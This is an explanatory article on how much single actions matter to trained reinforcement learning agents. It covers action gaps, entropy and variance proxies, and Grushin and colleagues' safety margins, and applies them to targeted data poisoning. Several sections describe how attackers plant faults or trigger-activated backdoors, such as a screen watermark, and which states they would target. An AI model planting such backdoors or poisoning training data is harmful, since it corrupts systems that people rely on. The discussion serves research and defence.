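# How much one action in one state matters to a trained reinforcement learning agent, and how that affects data poisoning

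## Policies, action values and data poisoning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward in future. How much a single action matters varies greatly from moment to moment. In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game in which each side slides a paddle up and down, an agent that moves the wrong way has plenty of time to come back if the ball is far away, but loses the point if the ball is right at the paddle. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) uses this contrast to introduce criticality, which is how much the choice of action in a state changes the results the agent can expect.

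Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that a model learns from. An attacker who wanted to plant a single mistake in a Pong agent would gain more by planting it at the moment when the ball arrives than while the ball is far away. But the agent may also have learned what to do at that moment most firmly, which would make the mistake harder to plant. Working out whether this is true requires some terms from reinforcement learning and computer security.

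### States, policies and returns

A state is the situation the agent faces at one time step. In Pong, that is roughly the positions and movements of the ball and paddles. The agent receives an observation of the state, which in Atari games is an image of the screen, and picks an action from a fixed list. There are four actions in Breakout and eighteen in Seaquest. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action, and here it is usually a neural network. Some policies always give the same action in the same state, while others give each action a probability and the agent draws one at random. After each action, the environment gives the agent a reward, which is a number, and moves to a new state. The transition probabilities are the probabilities of each new state, given the old state and the action.

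What the agent trains to maximise is its return, the total reward from some moment on, with later rewards discounted. If r₀ is the reward at the present step and r₁ the reward at the next, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Many agents learn an estimate of Q and follow a "greedy" policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate. The action gap in a state is the difference between the highest and second-highest action values. Because action values depend on the policy followed afterwards, two competent agents that play differently can have different action values and action gaps in the same state.

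### Two states to keep in mind

Imagine a paddle game with three actions and two states. In FAR the ball is a long way off, and in NEAR it is about to arrive.

| State | Left | Stay | Right | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| NEAR | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

If the only reward is 1 for winning the point and discounting is negligible, these action values are the chances of winning the point. The best action is the same in both states, and an agent that plays well has a 0.90 chance of winning from either. The states differ only in the values of the other actions.

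A further condition is that the agent never returns to either state, because an action value accounts for only a single deviation. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent with an endless supply of cake. Eating brings an immediate reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of sending the agent to a bad state for good. Abstaining brings nothing and changes nothing. The example is set up so that eating once and abstaining ever after is worth −ε, for some small ε, and never eating is worth 0, so the action gap is ε. But an agent that eats at every opportunity gets −ε/(1 − γ/2), which is nearly twice as bad when γ is close to 1, because half the time it returns to the cake and repeats the mistake.

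A poisoned agent is like the habitual cake-eater, since its policy has changed and it will make the same mistake on every visit. For this reason, *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) proposes a different quantity, the policy gap, which compares whole policies that differ at a state. This complication does not arise at FAR or NEAR because the agent cannot return to them. The loss from changing an action there is exactly the difference between two entries in the table, provided the poisoning leaves the rest of the policy unchanged.

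### Why separately trained agents end up with different policies

An agent has to estimate the true action values from experience, starting from random network weights, and the estimates from two training runs will not match. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, list the usual explanations: statistical noise, disturbances in the environment, optimisation that settles in different local minima, agents that explore different parts of the game, and training data whose distribution keeps shifting. The last two affect each other because an agent generates its own training data by acting, so an early accident in what it tries changes what it sees next and therefore what it learns.

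The resulting differences can be visible even when the returns are similar. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) used a standard method to train three agents to make a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run. One agent started with a small hop, another began by walking, and the third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some runs that trained a simulated robot arm to insert a peg produced a policy that turns the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This policy worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the real robot.

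Small action gaps account for part of this. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) considers a single state with two actions. If the error in each estimated action value is less than half the gap, the greedy action is the right one, and more accurate estimates won't change it. If the gap is tiny, the agent may well choose the wrong action, but this barely reduces its expected return. For the best two actions in the example, half the gap is 0.005 in FAR and 0.40 in NEAR. An agent that undervalues left by 0.01 and overvalues stay by 0.01 will choose stay in FAR but still choose left in NEAR.

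Measurements on Atari games partly support this. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, tracked how often the greedy action changes during training in DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values. A single update of the network changed the greedy action in roughly 10% of states. In Pong, it still changed in about 5% of states late in training, when the agent's play was arguably optimal and its score had stopped changing. Schaul and colleagues suggest that these late changes may occur in states where several actions have nearly equal value, and a learning rule that widens action gaps did reduce the churn substantially. They also found that most of the changes were not swaps between buttons that do the same thing.

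Eaton and colleagues instead compared agents after training. They trained agents repeatedly on Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, showed them all the same stored observations of expert play, and counted how often pairs of agents picked the same action. Agreement was low, which they attributed partly to small action gaps. Rounding the agents' action values to a fixed grid raised agreement, but in Breakout rounding alone also produced agents that agreed and scored badly, presumably because they agreed on wrong actions. Agreement is therefore informative only among agents that play well. From here on, "agreement" means the share of separately trained, high-performing agents that pick the same action in a state.

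Two agents can choose different actions in a state where the choice matters a great deal for both, because they would act differently afterwards. For example, a cheetah in mid-hop might fall over if it took the step that a walking cheetah would take, and a walking cheetah might fall over if it moved like the hopping one.

### What an attacker can change

The training data of a reinforcement learning agent consists of trajectories, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards. An attacker may tamper with any of these. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, give the example of a system that learns to recommend items to users. Blocking or faking a user's click poisons the reward, raising a teenager's recorded age poisons the state, and inserting a fake item into the list of recommendations poisons the action. *Efficient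 Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) adds an attack that alters the environment's transition probabilities, so that the same action can lead to a different state.

What an attacker can change also depends on whether the data exists before training begins. Some agents learn from a stored dataset, which an attacker has time to edit. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra et al., 2025) studies agents of this type that imitate recorded demonstrations and receive no reward. Other agents learn online, from experience they gather during training. An attacker can then change only the current batch, because later batches do not exist yet.

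Sun and colleagues describe how an online attacker can go wrong by judging actions by their immediate reward. The attacker wants to lower the agent's total reward, so in some state it lures the agent into the action with the smaller immediate reward. Several steps later, that action leads to a much larger reward. To do damage on purpose, an attacker therefore needs at least a rough idea of the action values.

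Every attack in this literature works under a poisoning budget, which limits how much data the attacker may change and by how much. Sun and colleagues limit the number of training iterations the attacker may interfere with and the size of the change in each one. *Execute Order 66* (Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) limits the share of observations the attacker may alter and how far each pixel may move. Because budgets can cover different kinds of changes, a claim that an action is "hard to change" means little without a stated budget. For example, a state that resists small changes to pixels may not resist changes to rewards.

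### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

An availability attack aims to make the agent bad at its task. This is the crudest kind of poisoning, and it is easy to notice because the agent plays badly. An integrity attack, or targeted poisoning, leaves general performance intact and plants one specific fault. Foley and colleagues compare the result to a self-driving car that drives well everywhere except on one particular road.

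"Targeted" has two meanings in work on poisoning reinforcement learning agents. For Sun and colleagues, and in much of the work before them, the target is an entire policy that the attacker wants the agent to learn. This can be hard to achieve. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) cites a result by Mohammadi and colleagues that determining whether it is feasible without direct access to the training process is NP-hard, even with finitely many states and actions (roughly, no known method handles every case quickly). Here the target is narrower. The attacker picks a target state and a target action, and wants the trained agent to take that action in that state and otherwise behave normally. In a variant, the attacker picks a pattern instead of a state, such as a watermark on part of the screen. This pattern, called a trigger, makes the poisoned agent take the target action wherever it appears. In the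 driving comparison, the trigger would be a billboard that someone can put up beside any road.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the agent. An attacker with white-box access can read the agent's network weights and compute how a given change to the data would alter them. One with black-box access has to work from the data alone or practise on a substitute agent. Since separately trained agents differ, a substitute may be a poor guide to the victim, and Foley and colleagues suggest this as one reason their own black-box attempt failed. Attackers can also differ in what they know about the environment. Sun and colleagues point out that much earlier work assumed an attacker who knew the exact transition probabilities and rewards, which is plausible for a small textbook problem but much less so for a video game.

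Data poisoning changes the policy an agent learns, while tampering with a trained agent's observations leaves the policy as it was and misleads the agent about its situation. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by whether the attacker acts during training or afterwards. An attacker who tampers with observations has to act at the decisive moment, but a poisoner doesn't, because the fault is already in the policy. Attacks with a trigger combine both methods, since someone corrupts the training data and someone later has to show the agent the trigger pattern.

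### Difficulty and harm

Suppose an attacker wants the trained agent to choose "stay" in both FAR and NEAR. For each state, the difficulty of the attack is the smallest amount of poisoning that makes the agent choose "stay", and the harm is the return the agent loses by doing so. In this example, the table shows the harm, 0.01 in FAR and 0.80 in NEAR, but not the difficulty. For a real network, someone has to measure the harm.

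The action gap alone may not show how hard it is to change an agent's action by poisoning its data. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, observe that with a large gap the agent is less likely to confuse the best action with another but loses more if it does, and that with a small gap both statements reverse. They are describing ordinary estimation error, whereas an attacker can choose the state and the direction of the error, and concentrate the whole poisoning budget on it. A neural network also uses the same weights for every state, so altered data from one part of the game can change the action in another. Some agents learn action probabilities directly, without estimating action values, so it is unclear how a large gap would protect them.

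In the same paper, Farahmand and colleagues train a policy to imitate the greedy one and weight each mistake by the action gap, because treating all mistakes alike can lead to surprisingly bad policies. A success rate for poisoning attacks also treats all mistakes alike. If an attacker forces "stay" in a hundred states like FAR and the agent meets each of them once, in separate games, the total loss is 1.0. If the attacker does the same in only two states like NEAR, the total loss is 1.6.

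## Estimating the importance of a choice from the agent's own outputs

At every step, an agent that learns action values estimates the value of each available action, and an agent that learns action probabilities assigns each one a probability. Proxy measures use these numbers to estimate criticality quickly, without continuing the game to see where another action would have led. Researchers have proposed several, for purposes such as timing an attack, speeding up training and helping people decide whether to trust a robot.

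### Formulas based on action values

The action gap is one such measure. It compares the best action with the second best. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead compare the actions that the agent likes most and least. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, their measure is

max π(a|s) − min π(a|s)

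The reasoning is that if a well-trained agent gives every action the same probability, the actions must be equally good, whereas a strong preference for one action means that the agent would lose reward by not taking it. For agents that learn action values, the softmax function first turns the values into probabilities, making each action's probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/T). The researcher chooses the "temperature" T, which can greatly change the scores. At T = 1, FAR scores 0.007 and NEAR scores 0.31. At T = 0.01, they score 0.58 and 1.00, and at T = 0.001, both score 1.00. The spread, which is the highest action value minus the lowest, does not depend on T.

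In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) subtract a state's mean action value from its highest. The mean is the return an agent can expect if it takes one uniformly random action and then returns to its policy, so the difference is the expected loss from one random action. They call a state critical if this loss exceeds a chosen threshold. They wanted to show people a robot's critical states before those people decided whether to use it.

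Other measures use the variance of the action values, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, described criticality as a number from 0 to 1, proportional to the variance of the action values under the best possible policy. Their later paper, *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), drops the reference to the best policy so that human trainers, who often don't know that policy, can supply the number. Spielberg and Azaria don't specify the scaling, but if returns lie between 0 and 1, one option is to divide the variance by 0.25, its largest possible value.

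Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, reach the same quantity from a different starting point. They ask how much of the uncertainty about the return disappears once the action is known. If the agent picks one action at random and follows its policy afterwards, the variance of its return has two parts:

variance of the return = variance of Q(s, a) across actions + average variance of the return for a fixed action

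The second part is the variance due to luck, which remains whichever action the agent takes. Subtracting it from the total leaves the variance of the action values. In NEAR, a random action wins the point with probability 0.35, so the return, which is 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. With the action fixed, the variance is 0.09 for left, 0.09 for stay and 0.0475 for right, which averages 0.0758. The choice of action therefore accounts for the remaining 0.1517, or two-thirds of the total. In FAR, it accounts for less than 0.1%.

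| Measure | Calculation | FAR | NEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action gap | highest minus second-highest action value | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Spread | highest minus lowest | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Highest minus mean | highest minus the average of all | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Variance | average squared distance from the mean | 0.00007 | 0.15 |
| Scaled variance | variance divided by 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.61 |

Karino and colleagues count the top 10% of states as critical. This avoids setting a threshold in units of reward, which differ from game to game, but a tenth of the states then count as critical even in a game where no choice matters. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, their method picked out frames in which the agent had to move towards the ball or lose it. It did not pick out a frame in which the ball was close to the paddle but the paddle was already certain to hit it.

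They also tested the measure in a small maze with a column of cliffs and a single opening. The variance was highest in the opening, as it should be. Agents that mostly stopped experimenting in high-variance states learned the shortest path in a median of 6,450 steps, compared with 22,815 for ordinary agents.

### Which other actions should count

All of these measures rank NEAR above FAR, but they can disagree sharply about a state with a different set of actions. Spielberg and Azaria give the example of a car on a straight, empty road. Almost any action is harmless, but a sudden turn could put the car into a wall. Suppose there are ten actions, nine worth 0.90 and a swerve worth 0. The spread is 0.90, higher than in NEAR, so by that measure this state is the most critical of the three. The highest value minus the mean is only 0.09, and the variance is 0.073, about half that of NEAR. The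 action gap is 0 because the best two actions are equally good, so by that measure it is the least critical.

To deal with such cases, Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it. If the agent swerves once in a thousand times, the weighted variance is 0.0008, which fits a human driver's judgment that the situation is not critical. The weighting also ties criticality more closely to the agent's policy, so a state's criticality can change as the agent improves. In their basketball example, an opening for a three-point shot matters less to a novice, who will probably miss, than to a professional.

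This repair suits a supervisor who wants to know where the agent is likely to go wrong on its own. It is less suitable for judging a poisoning attack, because the attacker chooses the target action and may well choose the swerve. If the target action is known, the loss is the highest action value minus the value of the target action. The spread is the largest loss that changing one action can cause, and the action gap is the smallest.

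The action gap also understates the importance of a choice when two actions do the same thing. If a second action in NEAR also moved the paddle left, the action gap there would be 0, even though the agent would still lose at least 0.80 by not moving left.

The problem of absurd actions is worse for robot arms, which can move in many ways that no competent policy would choose. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, study slight errors in the movements of arms that imitate recorded demonstrations. Their measure, SCRIM, considers only disturbances within a small limit and takes the one that makes failure most likely. To find it, they train a second network to disturb the robot. The training requires practice runs in the environment, so SCRIM is not a quick proxy.

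In a task where the robot picks up a hammer, SCRIM peaked just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. The variance and the highest minus the mean both missed this phase. Ciftci and colleagues then trained robots with extra weight on the states that each measure rated as critical. Across four simulated tasks, the average success rate was 48.5% without weighting, 49.2% with the variance, 46.0% with the highest minus the mean, and 61.5% with SCRIM. This is fairly strong evidence against using the two proxies for robot arms. It applies less well to Atari games, because the agent picks from a short list of buttons and can't make small errors in how it presses them.

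### Dangerous states and critical states

A state can be dangerous without being critical. If a crash is unavoidable, all actions are about equally bad, so every formula in the table gives a score near 0. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) make this point about self-driving cars in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*. They also describe a state that is critical but not particularly dangerous, in which a car follows another at a safe distance with more cars to its left and right. The state is critical because holding speed is far better than accelerating or changing lanes.

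They showed the practical difference with a driving agent trained on a simulated highway, using a search program that steered the surrounding cars to make the agent crash. When they rewarded the search for reaching states where highest minus mean was large, the crashes involved only slightly more violations of safe-driving rules than when they used a simple reward based on the distance to the car ahead. They then rewarded the search using a classifier trained on human judgements of which moments were dangerous. With this reward, the median share of moments that broke the rules was 32% in one of two starting set-ups, compared with 21% for the distance-based reward.

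A low score just before a crash is a serious failure when the measure is used to monitor safety, but it is correct when estimating the harm from a poisoned action, because an attacker gains nothing by changing the agent's action when the crash is already certain.

### Low entropy as a sign of a critical state

Huang and colleagues also propose a measure that needs only the agent's action probabilities. It uses entropy, which describes how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

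H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The sum runs over all actions. Entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. With three actions and natural logarithms, the maximum is 1.10. A policy that takes one action 98% of the time and each of the other two 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.11. Huang and colleagues call a state critical if its entropy is below a threshold. Like Lin and colleagues, they treat a strong preference as a sign that the choice matters.

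Estimating importance from how randomly the agent acts only works if the agent has some reason to act randomly when the choice doesn't matter. An agent trained purely to maximise its return has no such reason. It may always move left in FAR for a 0.01 advantage, and then every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used Soft Actor-Critic, a training algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. An agent trained this way gives up the bonus only where consistently choosing one action earns enough extra return to make up for it.

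Even then, they found action values more reliable. Their reason is that a policy may learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment, such as action clipping, which replaces any out-of-range command with the nearest permitted one. For example, if the strongest permitted steering command is 1, a policy that picks commands at random between 1 and 5 has high entropy but always turns the wheel fully.

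### How the estimates change during training

Every proxy depends on what the agent has learned so far, and an agent can lose accurate estimates it once had. *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the variance of action values over 2,000 episodes of training in a version of the cliff maze. The study compared two schedules for how often the agent tries a random action. One reduced the rate steadily, while the other reduced it only when the average reward reached a new best and otherwise raised it.

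The variance in the narrow opening between the cliffs was high early in training and later fell under the steady schedule, but it stayed high under the adaptive one. This difference did not show in the rewards, since both kinds of agent levelled off at about the same score after roughly 1,200 episodes. Both also visited the opening about equally often, around 6,000 times. The researchers also set up four critical scenes by hand in a highway driving simulation. The variance eventually fell in all four scenes with the steady schedule, while the agents' performance kept improving, but it fell in only one with the adaptive schedule.

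The fading in the maze must be an error in the estimates. The opening is 0.3 units high and each step is 0.5 units long, so a step up or down from inside it always ends on a cliff, however good the agent is. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that agents need varied experience of critical states to keep their estimates accurate. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because the agents that lost the information had tried the fatal up and down moves more evenly than the others. The maze pictures also come from single training runs. The researchers also warn that a high variance may reflect the agent's uncertainty about its action values rather than a real difference between the actions. This warning applies to all the value-based proxies.

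Poisoning can distort the estimates too. Suppose an attack on NEAR raises the agent's estimate for "stay" from 0.10 to 0.95. The action gap computed from the agent's outputs falls from 0.80 to 0.05, but choosing "stay" still reduces the agent's expected return by 0.80. A proxy for the harm of an attack should therefore be computed from the outputs of an agent trained on clean data.

### High entropy as a sign of a critical step

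Recent work on language-model agents uses entropy in the opposite way. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to answer questions by searching for information over several steps. Each action is a whole piece of text, such as a search query, a summary of a web page or a final answer. The paper defines a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward when the model samples its action in that state from its own policy and always takes the most likely action afterwards.

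The measurements cover 294 states from 70 questions. In more than half of the states, drawing a different action made almost no difference to the reward. In about 10%, the reward, which depends on whether the final answer is right, had a standard deviation above 0.4. High-criticality states had higher entropy than low-criticality ones (p = 0.002), though the two groups overlapped considerably. The reported effect size implies that a random high-criticality state has higher entropy than a random low-criticality one about 71% of the time.

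CARL uses entropy to decide in which states to try several alternative actions, and it trains the model only on those states. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 58.4 on a measure of answer quality when trained with CARL, against 57.0 with GRPO, a standard method that gives every action in a run equal credit. CARL trained on 32 actions per question, compared with 81 for GRPO. Choosing the states by entropy helped, since the score fell to 56.2 when Shen and colleagues chose them at random.

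Huang and colleagues compare the best action with all available actions, counted equally, while CARL compares only actions that the model might actually take. The table shows how this difference affects NEAR as a policy becomes more settled, with the action values held fixed.

| Chance of left / stay / right in NEAR | Entropy | Standard deviation, all actions equal | Standard deviation, weighted by the policy |
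|---|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |

The stakes in NEAR are the same in every row. An undecided agent has a lot to learn there, so a training method like CARL should focus on it. An agent that always moves left has nothing more to learn there, but it would lose just as much if someone changed its action. High entropy can therefore be a good sign that more training in a state will help, and low entropy can be a sign that a finished agent has learned that the choice there matters. The column that counts all actions equally is more relevant to harm from poisoning.

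Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, makes the link between entropy and policy-weighted variance precise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the weighted variance can never exceed

1 − Σ π(a|s)²

For the 98% policy this limit is about 0.04. A confident policy therefore cannot have a high weighted variance, even when the choice matters a lot. But a low weighted variance does not imply a confident policy, because a language model may split its probability between two phrasings that mean the same thing, and the weighted variance is then 0.

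Li also shows why one number is not enough. If two options differ in value by Δ and the agent takes the less likely one with probability p, the weighted variance is p(1 − p)Δ². A coin flip between options that differ by 0.2 gives 0.01, and a 99-to-1 preference between options that differ by 1 gives almost the same result. Entropy distinguishes the two cases because it is high in the first and low in the second. CARL has a related weakness. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is confidently wrong, CARL will not explore the alternatives and will do worse than GRPO.

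Two other studies also find high entropy or disagreement useful. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that training language models on only the 20% of tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest entropy worked at least as well as training on all of them. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots. It draws several possible movements from a trained policy and measures how much the network's internal representations of them differ. The differences were small while the arm moved through open space and larger just before a grasp. Giving states with larger differences more weight when training a program to choose between movements raised the robots' success rates.

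But *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) found that the pattern for tokens does not carry over directly to whole steps. Across more than 9,000 steps in text-based household tasks, even steps that began with very low entropy changed substantially during training.

Variation in the final reward can also mislead. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, study language models that call software tools over several turns. In one batch of runs, the model correctly refused to act at the turn in question every time, but the final reward still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later. To separate the effect of the action from the effect of later events, the researchers hold each action fixed and repeat the rest of the run several times. They then keep only the variance in reward between actions. This is the quantity that Karino and colleagues derived, except that the actions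 come from the model's own policy.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the turn with the higher variance between actions is the better one to train on. In one type of task, a tool that the model needs is missing at first and becomes available one turn later. The variance was 0.027 at the later turn and 0.010 at the earlier one. Training on the later turn raised accuracy from 14% to 28%, while training on the earlier turn lowered it to 9.5%. In another type of task, the user leaves out a necessary detail and supplies it a turn later. The earlier turn had the higher variance in this case, and training on it raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.3%, compared with 44.5% for the later turn. The second difference is small, and they describe that result as only directional.

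## Measuring importance by replacing the agent's actions

A proxy measure depends on what the agent has learned about the actions it does not take. A slower alternative is to make the agent take other actions and measure how much reward it loses.

### True criticality

Grushin and colleagues define true criticality as the expected loss of return when the agent takes n random actions in a row, starting at time t, and then goes back to its policy:

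c(t, n) = expected return under the policy − expected return if the next n actions are random

At each random step, every available action is equally likely, including the one the agent would have taken. If the agent always takes the best action, true criticality at n = 1 is therefore the quantity that the "highest minus mean" formula is meant to estimate. It is 0.55 in NEAR and 0.01 in FAR.

An exact calculation is rarely feasible, because even with three actions there are about 43 million possible sequences of 16 steps. Grushin and colleagues estimate the average from a sample instead:

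1. Play the game up to time t and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the agent play on for h steps, and add up the discounted rewards.
3. Reload the saved state, force n random actions, let the agent play normally for the rest of the h steps, and add up the rewards again.
4. Repeat step 3 with fresh random actions, and subtract the average result from the result of step 2.

Stopping at horizon h saves time but omits any later loss. If the random actions reduce later rewards by the same expected amount at every step, the omitted share of the loss is γ^h. With γ = 0.99, keeping this share below 1% requires a horizon of at least 459 steps. The assumption is doubtful in Pong, where a lost point is a single event, but any reward beyond this horizon still counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted value.

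The number of trials depends on how much the losses vary. After each trial, the program computes a margin of error, t × s/√N, where N is the number of trials so far, s is the standard deviation of the losses and t is about 2 for 95% confidence. It runs at least ten trials and stops once the margin is at most 0.2 units of reward. A standard deviation of 0.5 requires about 27 trials, and a standard deviation of 1 requires about 100.

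This method requires returning the simulator to an earlier state, either by loading a saved state or, if the simulator does not involve chance, by replaying the same actions from the start. It does not work with a simulator that involves chance and cannot save its state. The Atari emulator can save its state and always responds the same way to the same actions, so Grushin and colleagues ran step 2 only once. One of their agents, trained with APE-X, had some random noise in its action values, so a single run is only a sample for that agent. If a game involves chance, step 2 needs repeating.

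Because of chance, small differences also take very many reruns to measure. If someone reruns each of the three actions in FAR ten times, luck alone would give the average results a variance of about 0.01, roughly 150 times the real variance between the action values. Chen and colleagues, who rerun language-model agents in a similar way, subtract an estimate of the variance due to luck from the variance they measure. This removes the bias but not the noise, and telling 0.90 from 0.89 reliably would still take thousands of reruns of each action.

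### Other definitions

Grushin and colleagues considered measuring the loss against the best possible policy, which would make criticality depend only on the game, but this would require finding that policy first. They also considered the variance of the return, but rejected it because it can be higher when a random action does less damage. Suppose there are 21 actions, and the agent's choice is worth 100 while the other 20 are worth −100. A random action then lowers the return by about 190 on average, and the variance is 1,814. If the actions are instead worth −100, −90 and so on up to 100, and the agent still chooses the best one, a random action lowers the return by only 100 on average, but the variance is 3,667.

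Measuring the loss against the agent's own policy also has a drawback. If the agent is about to make a fatal mistake, random actions can hardly make the outcome worse and may even improve it, so true criticality is low or negative.

### Safety margins

An agent cannot compute true criticality while it plays, because the calculation requires running the game forward many times. Grushin and colleagues therefore use true criticality to calibrate a proxy that the agent can compute immediately. The result is a safety margin, the largest number of random actions the agent can take without the expected loss exceeding a limit the user chooses. If the limit is 0.5, the safety margin in NEAR is 0, because a single random action leads to an expected loss of 0.55.

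The experiments used Pong and Beamrider, a game in which the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemy ships. Each game had one agent trained with APE-X, which learns action values, and one trained with A3C, which learns action probabilities. The proxy was the highest action value minus the lowest for APE-X, and the highest log action probability minus the lowest for A3C.

For each agent, the researchers played 1,000 episodes and picked one moment from each. High proxy values are rare, so they picked half the moments at random and the other half to cover the range of proxy values evenly. At each moment, they recorded the proxy and estimated the true criticality for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They discarded the 5% of moments with the highest proxy values, where data was sparse, and smoothed the rest into a curve for each n. At each proxy value, the curve gives the level that true criticality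 stays below 95% of the time. To find a safety margin, the program checks the curves at the current proxy value, in order of n, until one exceeds the user's limit. Collecting the data for all four agents took about a week on one computer, but looking up a margin takes almost no time.

In Beamrider, a single random action had very little effect on the A3C agent unless the proxy was above 5, but sixteen random actions did noticeable damage even when the proxy was only 1. For up to four random actions, the proxy also gave many false positives, with many moments having a true criticality of about 0 even at the highest proxy values.

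In Pong, the A3C agent won almost every point, but when its proxy for importance was between 4 and 8, it underestimated how much the state mattered. An agent can evidently play very well without accurate estimates for the actions it avoids. For the APE-X agent, 32 random actions often did less harm than 16. Its play stayed disrupted for a while after the random actions ended, so it sometimes lost a second point, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

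### How accurate the margins are

To check the curves, Grushin and colleagues fitted them to 800 of the moments, leaving out the top 5%, and tested them on the other 200. The true criticality should exceed the 95% curve in 5% of the test cases. Across the 24 combinations of game, agent and n, it exceeded the curve in 0% to 7% of cases. With 200 test cases, chance can shift the result by about three percentage points, so the match is good, though the curves are slightly too cautious overall. But these rates are averages over all proxy values, and Grushin and colleagues roughly estimate that the error at a particular value could be as large as 8 to 10 percentage points.

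They then checked whether the margins shrink before the agent loses its ship, using 100 episodes of Beamrider.

| Agent | Limit on the loss | Average margin | Four steps before death | One step before death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 0.5 | 3.09 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 9.20 | 3.42 | 2.48 |
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.72 | 4.50 | 2.00 |

The A3C agent's margins were well below average four steps before death, but the APE-X agent's barely dropped until later. The proxy was in its top 5%, which corresponds to the lowest 5% of safety margins, just before 47% of the A3C agent's deaths and 22% of the APE-X agent's. Grushin and colleagues conclude that a person who supervised only 5% of the A3C agent's decisions could potentially prevent almost half of its losses. They did not test whether intervening then would have saved the ship.

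The high proxy value in this example may overstate the harm from poisoning. The agent was about to lose the ship through its own actions, so the true criticality was probably low. Grushin and colleagues suggest that the proxy was high because the choice had mattered in similar situations during training. A supervisor benefits from such a warning, even though an attacker would gain little by changing the action.

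### Replacing decisions throughout a game

True criticality concerns a short stretch of play. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2021) instead replace decisions throughout the game, then work out which replacements made the agent perform worse. They borrow the method from software testing, where a line of code is suspected of being faulty if it runs often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones.

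The first time the agent reaches a state in a run, the program decides at random whether to replace the agent's action with a default one, usually a repeat of the previous action. It then keeps that choice for every later visit to the state in that run. A run counts as a success if the score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that successes and failures are roughly balanced. After many runs, a state ranks high if the runs that replaced the agent's action there tended to fail. Repeating the replacement resembles a poisoned policy more closely than true criticality does, since a poisoned agent also repeats its mistake.

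To test the ranking, the researchers let the agent make its own decisions only in the highest-ranked states and used the default action everywhere else. In Pong, the agent needed to keep its decisions in 21% of the states to recover 90% of its usual score, compared with 79% of the states when they were ranked at random. The agent visited those 21% often, so they accounted for 42% of the steps. In Space Invaders, 30% of the states were enough to reach the same threshold, but they covered 93% of the steps, so the ranking did little to simplify the agent's play. In six of the 23 Atari games, the reduced policy never reached 90%. Too many states went unranked, even though the researchers had shrunk the screen to 18 by 14 grey pixels to keep the number of states manageable.

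Pouget and colleagues repeated the experiments with a random default action, and in most games the results differed by less than 10%. They also compared a good policy with a bad one in CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In the 10% of states ranked most important, the two policies chose the same action 80% of the time. They suggest that training gets the most important decisions right first. The evidence is limited because CartPole has only two actions, so two random policies would match half the time.

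### Learning from recordings of play

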